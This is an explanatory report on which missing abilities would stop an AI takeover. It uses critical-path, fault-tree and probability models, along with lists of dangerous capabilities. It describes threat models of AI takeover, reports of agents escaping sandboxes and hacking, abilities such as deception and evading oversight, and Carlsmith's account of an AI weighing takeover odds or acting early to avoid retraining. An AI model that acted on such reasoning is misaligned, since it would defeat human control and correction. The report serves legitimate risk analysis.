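# Which missing abilities would stop an AI takeover

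## What AI takeover and capability gaps are

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. It has never happened. Much of the debate about whether it could happen soon is about what AI systems cannot do. Some people conclude that the systems cannot be dangerous because they lack a particular skill, such as running a project for a year or handling physical objects, while others question whether the systems would need that skill to be dangerous.

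After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) by 2030, a reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI. Jim had such a job and was seeing nothing like superintelligence. Patel conceded much of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), noting that OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot be his video editor even though it can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

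A common answer to people like Jim is that AI will gain the abilities it lacks. The essay *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* gives this answer to the objection that AI will be bad at strategic planning and helpless in the physical world. It points out that AI could not write working code until 2021, but was writing code on its own by 2025. This answer relies on a forecast, which readers may doubt. Whether a takeover needs the missing skill is a separate question, and it would matter even if AI never gained that skill.

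### AI takeover

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes this from a group of people using AI to seize power over everyone else. He also points out that someone who predicts human disempowerment must show both that AI systems might gain vast power and that people would lose control as a result.

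People could also lose influence slowly, without any seizure of power. The 2025 paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. Voting and consumer choice then count for less. Institutions also tend to serve people partly because they cannot run without them, and that protection weakens too. The end state might resemble a takeover, but gradual loss requires AI that is good and cheap enough for people to keep choosing it, while a takeover requires AI systems that can get their way when people resist.

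AI could contribute to a catastrophe that kills a great many people but leaves humans in charge. For example, an AI system might help someone start an epidemic, or a badly controlled military system might fire on the wrong target. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by military force, but he thinks that poorly controlled AI already poses large-scale threats "well short of a full-blown takeover". A good argument against takeover therefore does not show that AI is safe.

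Others think a takeover could come much sooner. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down.

### Capability gaps

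A capability gap is something people or institutions can do that a given AI system cannot do, or does much worse. The system includes its tools, so a model may have gaps that close once it can run programs and search the web. The definition includes institutions because they can do things that no single person can. A shipyard, for example, can keep a project going for ten years, so an AI system that matches any one worker may still fall far short of the shipyard. Critics often name continual learning as a gap, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training, without a full retraining.

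An ability is different from the resources and access needed to use it. A trained pilot without an aeroplane lacks a resource, and one who is not allowed through the airport gate lacks access. For an AI system, resources include money, computing power and machinery, while access includes accounts, network connections, permissions and people's trust.

A lack of permission can stop an AI system before anyone learns whether it has the ability to do a task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes telling Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's new model, to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and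 county governments for the first issues. It then asked for permission to start sending public-records requests, but Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead. He stopped too early to find out whether Fable also lacked the ability to run the business, though he suspected that a person would have to put in a few hours a week. The difference matters because people can grant access in an afternoon, and can sometimes withdraw it as fast, while a missing ability may take years of research to supply.

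### What AI systems can do, and how unevenly

As of December 2026, the best AI systems can do expert work across much of what people do with a computer. They have solved Millennium Prize problems. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says they write nearly all the code at many companies, though those companies still need their engineers and ship software only moderately faster. In January, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later, *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) recounts, he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what finance specialists with master's degrees and doctorates had done in weeks or months. Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console. It found no public instructions, so it read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first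 try. Steckler notes that agents have also hacked companies and escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. AI systems do less well at other work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 completes about 16% of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work that Todd cites, and Narayanan reports that agents doing open-ended research show limits in creativity and judgment. Robots lag too. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027.

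AI models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which researchers call jaggedness. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner traces the term to a study that Mollick co-authored. Among tasks that seem about equally hard to a person, some are easy for an AI model, some are borderline and some are out of reach, so a line drawn around what the model can do would be jagged. In Toner's first example, the leading models of 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions that can't be answered with a web search. But they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

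Mollick thinks that jaggedness in the newest models is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. His best example is a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable rebuilt it as a website covering all 35 major works on the list, annotated the poems using Auden's own scholarship, and made no major errors that Mollick or other AI models could find. He thought the job would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not detect any of them itself. Bhatia (2026) is less ready to dismiss simple errors, writing in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* that models "can still make basic blunders".

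Plenty of people expect the hollows to fill in soon. Toner gives four reasons why they might last.

- Some tasks are easy to check. Developers can train a model by trial and reward wherever they have a dependable signal of success, and that is why mathematics and coding have advanced so fast. Business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. Even planning a child's summer camps, which taxes nobody's intellect, offers no obvious score.
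- Some tasks come with their context written down. A programmer can paste a code base into a model. One of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University manages grant money through several awkward web portals, with guidance documents that are partly out of date, and she has to know which person to call for an exception.
- In some settings, other people are trying to make the system fail. A scientist using AI in a laboratory has no such opponent, but a military user does, and so does any business that exposes its AI system to the open web. Outsiders can hide instructions in text that the system will read, a trick known as prompt injection.
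- Physical work differs from mental work, and the border between them is blurry. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts, finds that they do not quite work, and builds others. A senior colleague could advise him over a video call, so by a common definition the advice counts as mental work. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system giving it well without decades of tinkering to draw on.

Todd disputes the first of these reasons. He thinks people confuse being worse at a task with not improving quickly at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He cites the legal benchmark, on which GPT-5.4 could not complete any tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 had reached 16% by November. He also cites a test in which models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and researchers compare the scores with those of human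 experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. His evidence is good against the claim that hard-to-check skills aren't improving, but 16% is still a low score, and the evidence has less bearing on Toner's other reasons.

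The two are also more similar than they look. Toner says that AI may surpass people at most or all things in the long run and be very disruptive in the short run. She asks her audience to watch the order in which abilities arrive and how much time passes between them.

### Why "human-level" is a poor marker of danger

If abilities arrive at different times, there is no single date when AI reaches human level, because a system will pass people at one skill years before it passes them at another. If "human level" means matching people at everything, a system will qualify only when it matches them at the last skill, and by then it will probably be far better than people at most of the others.

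Each kind of harm requires certain abilities, resources and forms of access, and fails without them. An AI could meet all of these requirements well before it matches every human skill. For example, one top Go program was stronger than any professional in ordinary play, but below human level at something that looks basic to Go. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it repeatedly by slowly encircling its stones, a threat that a decent human player would have seen.

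The label "human-level" can also mislead by overstating what a system could do. No person alive could take over the world alone, and neither could a system that only equalled one person and ran as a single copy with no money or network connection.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have a similar problem. Mollick uses the term for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. His definition leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people. That is reasonable for judging a product, but we can't learn what harm a system could do from whether it meets the definition.

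### The critical path

Project planners use the critical path method to tell which delays matter. Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed it in the late 1950s for scheduling large projects. A planner lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take, and notes which tasks must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the earliest date the project can finish.

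Take a small house with six tasks. Starting times count the weeks that have passed since work began.

| Task | Length in weeks | Must wait for | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 3 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frame | 4 | foundation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Roof | 2 | frame | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Wiring and plumbing | 3 | roof | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Plaster and paint | 3 | wiring and plumbing | 12 | 12 | 0 |
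| Fence | 2 | foundation | 3 | 13 | 10 |

The first five tasks must be done in sequence and take 3 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 15 weeks, so the house cannot be ready sooner. The fence can go up at any time after the foundation. Its slack is the gap between its earliest start and the latest start that still meets the finishing date, which is 13 − 3 = 10 weeks. If the roofers come a week late, the house is a week late, but the fence builders can come nine weeks late without delaying the move. Paying for a second fence crew would therefore gain the owners nothing. If the fence builders come twelve weeks late, they finish in week 17, which delays the finishing date by two weeks.

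In discussions of AI, the critical path means the requirements that decide whether and when a system becomes dangerous. An ability that AI systems lack today can be off this path for two reasons. A takeover might need the ability, but AI systems will gain it before the other requirements are in place. Or a takeover may not need it at all, which could be true of some human skills. A takeover could also come about by several routes, each with its own requirements and so its own critical path.

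## The argument, premise by premise

If an AI takeover could happen in several ways, anyone who is reassured because AI lacks some ability has to say which of those ways the lack would prevent. The critical-path argument has four premises.

1. There are several routes by which AI systems could take over.
2. Each route requires only some of the things that people and institutions can do.
3. A missing ability rules out a takeover only if every otherwise workable route requires it.
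4. For many of the abilities that critics name, nobody has shown that every such route requires them.

The lack of one of those abilities therefore does not show that AI systems are unable to take over. A takeover might still be unlikely, and every route might be closed today for some other reason. The argument is also only about what AI systems could do, and a system that had everything it needed might never try.

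A missing ability would stop an AI takeover only if every route to takeover required it. Nobody believes that every route involves editing video, so GPT-6's failure as a video editor is not reassuring. Continual learning is a harder case, because it is easy to imagine every large plan needing it.

### Objections to the premises

Some critics think the routes in the first premise are too vague to count. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, noted a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat, and sketched pathways for six kinds of risk to help fill the gap. Two vague accounts may also look different but depend on the same difficult step.

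Critics had complained that arguments for AI risk depend on a series of events all happening in turn. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that there are multiple pathways, each of which could be enough by itself, so people have to deal with all of them. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, gave examples. In the classic story, an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, improves itself, escapes to the internet and gathers resources in secret before it strikes. In another, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that never escapes, and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages other AI projects. The second AI needs its owner's trust, but it does not need to escape or hide.

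Those two stories make the first premise plausible. Sotala's full list overstates the number of routes to takeover because it includes disasters in which AI systems do catastrophic damage before people contain them. But two workable routes are enough for the critical-path argument if one of them doesn't require the ability in question.

The second premise faces a different problem, which is that people would fight back. Opponents look for weaknesses, as Kellin Pelrine did with the Go program. If any large weakness could lose the contest, each route would require nearly every ability, and a jagged system would fail. But some people with obvious weaknesses have had enormous power. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorised to control a nuclear arsenal. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*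 (Luuk, 2026) adds that leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done great harm while understanding little about economics or public health. Those leaders had officials who obeyed them. The examples show that access can make up for a lack of skill, but they don't show that an AI system could easily get such access.

The third premise is close to a definition, but "rules out" is a strong condition. A missing ability that blocks nine out of ten routes to takeover does not rule one out, though it may make one much less likely. Critics are right about this, so the argument has to be stated in probabilities. Abilities also come in degrees. Deceiving one engineer and winning over a whole country both take persuasion, but they are separate requirements. As Sotala notes of biological weapons, how much skill would be dangerous depends on how good the world's defences are.

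A critic can challenge the fourth premise by trying to supply the missing proof. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind first argues that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. It then uses tests on stand-in tasks to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, which is enough for safety if every route to severe harm requires both.

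This is the right kind of argument, and the reviewers praise its clarity, but its scope is limited. DeepMind was assessing harm from a model that pursues its own aims covertly, so the finding that stealth is necessary is unsurprising. An AI system would need less stealth if people knowingly handed it power, and Sotala lists several reasons why they might, including competitive pressure and misplaced confidence in the system. The second step also applies only to the model that DeepMind tested, and much stronger models have been released since.

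### Routes as sets of requirements

Write S for the set of everything a system has, including its abilities, resources and access. Write R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ for the routes, each of which is a set of requirements. The system is dangerous when it meets every requirement of at least one route:

Rᵢ ⊆ S for at least one i.

A missing ability is a blocking gap if it belongs to every route that would otherwise be workable.

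Suppose there are three routes to a takeover: one needs hacking and persuasion, another persuasion and robotics, and the third hacking and robotics. A system that cannot control robots can still use the first route, and a system that lacks only hacking or only persuasion also has one route left, so no single gap blocks a takeover. But a system that lacks both robotics and persuasion has no route left, because every route needs at least one of them. A sceptic who names two gaps can therefore be right that a takeover is blocked, even if neither gap would block it alone.

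Safety engineers use the same logic in fault tree analysis. They start from an accident and work backwards through "and" gates, where several things must go wrong together, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. The analysis produces minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident. A route to takeover corresponds to a cut set. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. They also explain that it fits AI badly because it assumes engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment.

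### When a system would become dangerous

A route opens when the last of its requirements arrives, and danger begins when the first route opens. So:

date of danger = the minimum over routes of the latest arrival date among that route's requirements.

If t(q) is the date when requirement q is met, the date of danger is minᵢ max t(q), where the maximum is over every q in Rᵢ. The minimum is over routes, because one complete route is enough for a takeover. Building a house would involve only the maximum, because the builders have to finish every task.

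Suppose route A's requirements are met in years 1, 2 and 5, and route B's in years 2, 3 and 3. A opens in year 5 and B in year 3, so the date of danger is year 3. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | A opens | B opens | Date of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A's last ability slips from year 5 to year 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| People close route B | 5 | never | 5 |
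| A's last ability arrives in year 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B's first ability slips from year 2 to year 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| One of B's year-3 abilities slips to year 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Route A needs the year-5 ability, but delaying that ability changes nothing unless people also close route B, so a critic who looks only at route A might be wrongly reassured. The ability still matters because an early breakthrough could bring the danger forward by a year. Route B needs the year-2 ability as much as the other two, but that ability could arrive a year late without making any difference. Being required and being last to arrive are separate properties, and an ability can have either one without determining the date.

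An inability argument needs a claim about when, if ever, AI will gain the missing ability, as well as a claim about what each route to takeover requires. If every route requires the ability, the danger never arrives as long as AI never gains it, but if AI gains it in year 1, its absence protects people for only a year.

The formula assumes that a requirement stays met once a system has met it. That is reasonable for many skills, but people can revoke a password or improve their defences. The formula also treats the arrival dates as fixed, although one ability could help AI systems gain another.

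Closing route B may have downsides. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that measures against one failure can make another worse. For example, restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some risks but can also concentrate power.

### The chance that some route is open

Nobody knows when each requirement will be met, so it helps to work with probabilities. Suppose there are three routes to takeover with four requirements each. Every requirement has a 0.7 chance of being met by a given date, except for one doubtful ability, which has a 0.2 chance. Assume for now that all the requirements are independent and that the routes share none of them, except possibly the doubtful ability.

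If all three routes need the doubtful ability, each has three other requirements. The chance that a given route meets all three is 0.7³ = 0.343. The chance that at least one route meets all three is 1 − (1 − 0.343)³, or about 0.72. The doubtful ability itself has a 0.2 chance, so the chance that some route is open is 0.2 × 0.72, or about 0.14.

If only one route needs the ability, that route is open with probability 0.2 × 0.7³, or about 0.07. Each of the other two routes is open with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The chance that at least one of the three is open is 1 − (0.93 × 0.76 × 0.76), or about 0.46.

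The doubtful ability is just as likely in both cases, but the risk is more than three times as high in the second. If someone proved that AI systems will never gain this ability, the risk would fall from 0.14 to zero in the first case but only from 0.46 to 0.42 in the second.

The independence assumption is doubtful. A better training method may improve many abilities at once, and a good security team may close several routes together. If all the 0.7 requirements arrive together or not at all, the figure in the second case rises from 0.46 to 0.70. If instead the routes share three requirements and each has one of its own, with the doubtful ability among the separate ones, the figure falls to about 0.32. Assuming independence could therefore make the figure too low or too high, depending on whether the requirements are linked mostly within routes or between them. The numbers are only an illustration,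 since no one has measured a chance of 0.7 for any real requirement.

### Many routes or one long chain

People who think an AI takeover is unlikely often describe a chain of conditions that must all hold, while people who think it is likely tend to describe many separate ways for things to go wrong. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each. Joseph Carlsmith models existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true, while Nate Soares models it as a set of conditions, any of which could cause a catastrophe. If six independent conditions each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of catastrophe is about 12% when all six are required and more than 99.9% when any one is enough.

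A commenter in the online discussion *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* called the choice between disjunctive and conjunctive a false dichotomy, correctly noting that any statement built from "and" and "or" can be rewritten in either form. For example, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that the risk is serious, even though four layers of protection must all fail in their model. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each layer had an even chance of holding, and the layers were independent, all four would fail about 6% of the time. If all four shared a weakness, the figure could be as high as 50%.

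The substantive question is how much the routes have in common. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula with two paths to disaster:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that someone builds transformative AI, and p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes control. If it does, people come out well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible (open to correction). The chance that it is not well aligned is p₃, and the chance that it is not corrigible is p₄. If all four are 0.5, the total risk of a bad outcome is about 0.19. Setting p₃ to zero lowers the risk only to about 0.13, because the AI may still not be corrigible. Setting p₁ or p₂ to zero removes the risk entirely, because a bad outcome requires that someone builds the AI and that it takes control.

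Luuk's paper, from November 2026, has the most explicit recent chain. It concerns a fast takeoff, in which an AI system gains catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks. The chain has six links:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either knows enough already to cause a catastrophe or does not.
3. If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
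5. Knowledge and control together make it competent to cause one.
6. It quickly puts that competence to catastrophic use.

The chain allows two routes, because a system can either start with enough knowledge or learn it fast. The rest of the chain is the same for both. Luuk thinks fast learning is implausible when it depends on physical experiments. That would rule out the second route but not the first, so Luuk puts more weight on the fourth link, where people could require several independent approvals before any system gains control of something dangerous.

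The chain describes one family of routes well. But Luuk says that it is sufficient for a fast catastrophe, not necessary, and that catastrophes might also happen by accident or more slowly. A takeover that took three years would still count. Breaking the chain therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Luuk's broader scheme has more than one route as well. It scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, and describes a system's impact on the world as

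IKC + KC + C.

The first term covers discovery, the second following known procedures, and the third the direct use of power. If K = 0.5 and C = 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6 when I = 1 and 1.2 when I = 0. If C = 0, the total is zero. Because control (C) appears in every term and intelligence (I) in only one, a complete lack of control would be a blocking gap in this scheme, but a lack of intelligence would not.

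Luuk offers the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, so the modeller has to justify treating each factor as essential to that route. They note that a single act can have lasting effects even if the system never runs again, and that a system without tools can influence the world through people who act on its output. Luuk counts communication as a form of control, which deals with the second example. But this means that every AI system in use has some control, so the practical question is how much control is too much.

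Luuk also ran 3,000 simulations to see how far intelligence speeds up discovery. In each one, an agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses one at a time. Its intelligence is the chance, β, that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, it picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When useful hypotheses are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 can be at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. The largest advantage in the simulations was 8.9 times. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software. Adding approval delays to the software case cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, because a fixed wait slows an agent proportionally more when it wastes little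 time on bad guesses.

These results depend on how Luuk set up the model. Every agent spends the same time on a given test, however intelligent it is, so slow tests were bound to limit the smartest agent. The simulations don't show whether a takeover would need new physical experiments. If every route to a takeover needs slow experiments, the sceptics' argument looks strong. Luuk accepts that progress could be very fast on a route that needs only software.

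The number of AI systems matters too. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that several conditions must all hold for any one system to cause disaster, and puts their combined probability at 5.25%. It puts the overall risk at about 25% because people will build many systems. If the outcomes were independent, five or six systems would be enough to raise the risk to that level. The post describes the outcomes as highly correlated, and if so, more systems would be needed.

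### Requirements and routes that nobody has listed

These models all begin with a list of abilities, and experts don't agree on what should be in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes disagreement about which combination or level of abilities a loss of control would require. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities are necessary, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous.

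An AI takeover may have requirements that nobody has thought of, so a system could have everything on a published list and still fail. Such requirements would make takeover harder, whereas proponents of the critical-path argument tend to stress unknown routes that would make it easier. Luuk uses Archimedes to show how intelligence can fall short. He was brilliant enough to lay foundations for integral calculus, but he could not have discovered relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the results of experiments on light, and no one in ancient Syracuse could have listed these as requirements.

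Both kinds of ignorance change the risk in the earlier example, which was 0.46 when only one route needed the doubtful ability. If each route has an additional requirement we didn't list, also at 0.7, the risk falls to about 0.34. If we instead missed a fourth route with four requirements at 0.7, the risk rises to about 0.59. We have no good way to tell which mistake is larger.

An AI takeover may require abilities that nobody has listed, which is a fair reason to doubt confident predictions that it will happen. But this possibility offers little reassurance, because nobody can watch for an ability they haven't identified. It also doesn't support the claim that a particular named ability, such as continual learning, is the one whose absence prevents takeover.

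### Who has to prove what

Someone who says that AI is safe because it cannot learn from a year of work needs to show that every otherwise workable route to takeover requires that ability, while someone who says that AI could take over next year needs to show that at least one route will have all its requirements met by then. Weak evidence for the first claim does not strengthen the second.

Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. They argue that stories about AI destroying humanity sound speculative, but that survival stories may be just as speculative, and sceptics rarely spell theirs out. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that those who predict destruction need to describe a concrete mechanism. Svarc's example is nation-states, which have long-term goals and come into conflict with people. That alone doesn't seriously challenge the view that they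 won't destroy humanity. One would need to describe the weapons and the people in charge of them. Svarc is writing about the goals of AI systems, but the same standard is fair for their abilities. If nobody can describe a route to destruction, the evidence that one exists is weak.

Vredenburgh shows in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that high stakes are a less decisive reason than they seem for making developers prove their systems are safe. The precautionary principle requires decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, but it does not specify how many decisions to consider together. Suppose each new AI model adds an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who looks at one model may see a small risk and a large benefit, but the combined risk from a hundred models is about 39%.

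Even so, it seems right to ask more of a developer who wants to use an inability argument to justify releasing a powerful system. The developer can test the system, and most of the people a mistake would harm had no say in the decision. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call on developers of the most advanced AI to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the methods undefined. A developer could therefore comply without checking whether every route to takeover requires the missing ability.

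When a developer fails to show that a gap blocks every route, the system's status is unknown. It might lack one other requirement or several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, describes growing evidence that AI systems have particular abilities that could undermine human control, but it judges current systems' abilities insufficient to cause a full loss of control. It supports that judgement by citing the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in February, well before GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2.

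## How to tell whether an ability is required

Nobody can say that a missing ability blocks every route to takeover without some idea of what each route requires. Researchers and campaigners have tried several times to list these requirements. Their lists overlap a good deal, but most name abilities that would help an AI system take over, rather than abilities it would need.

### Lists of dangerous abilities

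The nearest thing to an official list is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name seven abilities that bear on loss of control:

- acting as an agent, which includes making plans, delegating, using many tools and pursuing goals despite obstacles
- deception, or systematically giving others false beliefs
- theory of mind, or working out what people believe, want and are likely to think
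- situational awareness, such as knowing that a test is under way
- evading oversight by getting around monitoring or disabling it
- persuasion
- replication and adaptation, which means making copies or variants of itself and keeping them running

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. A system could fit that description while hiding on rented servers with no power over humanity's future, so takeover may require more. They call their list of seven abilities non-exhaustive and do not claim that a system would need all of them. Besides ability, they say, the system must tend to use its abilities harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI can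 reach and is permitted to do.

The 2025 edition had a longer table that included AI development, offensive hacking and general research, which are all missing from the 2026 table. It also said that experts did not know which combinations of abilities, if any, would let an AI system undermine human control, and that AI development can enable other abilities. This last point matters when using the 2026 table to look for gaps, because a system that cannot persuade people but can build better AI systems might build one that can persuade them.

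Unlike the two tables, the website TakeOverBench connects the abilities to particular routes. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026 to track progress towards takeover. They took nine dangerous abilities from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and assigned them to four scenarios.

| Scenario | Abilities listed |
|---|---|
| AI uses weapons of mass destruction | situational awareness, long-horizon planning, hacking, spreading copies of itself, and three others |
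| AI persuades and manipulates people | situational awareness, long-horizon planning, hacking, spreading copies of itself, and two others |
| AI systems in powerful positions collude | situational awareness, long-horizon planning, political strategy |
| AI improves itself | AI development |

This is the right format for finding missing abilities that would block takeover. If the lists were correct and these were the only routes, no single missing ability would block it, because no ability appears in all four rows. But a system that lacked both long-horizon planning and AI development would have no route left.

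But the lists were not built to show which abilities are required. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that such a scenario becomes possible once AI has the listed abilities. That would make the abilities sufficient together, but a takeover might not need every one of them. Even their sufficiency is doubtful, because the lists leave out resources and access. A system that is good at AI development would still need computing power, and people would have to let it work or fail to notice it working.

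TakeOverBench's founders admit in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that nobody knows exactly where the danger levels are, or always knows how to measure them. Many of the site's scores are also old. At one point it was using a 13-month-old result from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for weapons acquisition, so a low score may only mean that nobody has run the test on a newer model.

### Whether a system would try

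The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for an AI system to attempt a takeover deliberately and rationally, and sorts the prerequisites into three kinds.

- Agency: the system makes plans, acts on them consistently, and knows enough about the world to notice plans that lead to takeover.
- Goals: it cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and pay off.
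- Incentives: attempting a takeover looks better to it than the alternatives. This depends on its chance of success, how much it would gain, how bad failure would be, how good its best peaceful option is, and any inhibitions it has about the actions involved.

Suppose a system with no inhibitions values a successful takeover at 100, its best peaceful option at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. Attempting a takeover is the better choice for it only if the chance of success is above 60%. If the system values failure at −100, perhaps because people would delete the system, the chance has to be above 80%.

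A missing ability can therefore matter even if no route strictly requires it. If poor robotics cut the chance of success from 70% to 50%, the first system would choose its peaceful option. This supports the sceptics, but only if the system judges its chances well and people leave it a decent peaceful option. Carlsmith assumes that the system's estimates are reasonably accurate. He notes that a takeover might start with AI systems that want only a little more freedom or a few more resources. He does not identify which skills would make a takeover succeed, because his scheme combines them all into the chance of success.

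A system might also decide not to wait for good odds, because its developers could retrain it to have different goals or abandon it. This worry has led people to ask what the "minimum viable takeover AI" would look like. It might be below human level at many mental tasks and far above it at others, with some of the odd failings of current models. If so, defences that a superintelligence would easily foresee might work against it.

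Some commenters doubt parts of this picture. One expects any system with a real chance of success to be fairly rational overall. Another thinks a system weaker than the rest of the world combined would usually do better by other means. The idea is speculative, but it is a useful corrective to lists that require every ability to match the best humans.

### Thresholds for the system as a whole

Some people look for one overall level at which AI becomes dangerous, rather than listing separate abilities. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This requires the skills of top chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting people and groups, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. The post claims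 that AI agents will not pose an existential risk before they can match humans at strategic action.

Commenters raised two objections. The first was that the standard would keep rising, because people would have AI help of their own. The author agreed that people could in principle stay ahead this way, but expected AI systems to be able to use many of the same aids. The second was that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money would not be a threat. The author replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman, because the definition includes having the resources to act.

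That reply makes the definition more accurate but less useful for prediction. If an agent counts as strategically superhuman only when it has the skill, money and access to outdo the best human groups, then calling it that is close to saying it could win. The claim that nothing weaker is dangerous also needs more support. An AI system might be bad at politics but good enough at AI research to build a successor that excels at politics, or people might give it a lot of power without it manoeuvring to get it.

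The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran into a similar difficulty. He had defined a "takeover-capable AI", roughly, as one that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried and nobody else had powerful AI. His definition included cases where the AI helps its developers or a hostile government seize power, which this report doesn't count as AI takeover. A commenter objected that existing AI might already qualify, because a company or country guaranteed to be the only one with powerful AI would have a huge advantage, however modest its current models were. Whether an AI met the definition depended mostly on the condition that rivals had no powerful AI.

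The commenter suggested comparing two futures instead. In one, AI companies immediately become good at protecting their future models. In the other, thieves steal the current model first, and the companies then become just as good at protecting later ones. If the theft at least doubles the risk of takeover, the current model is dangerous enough to matter.

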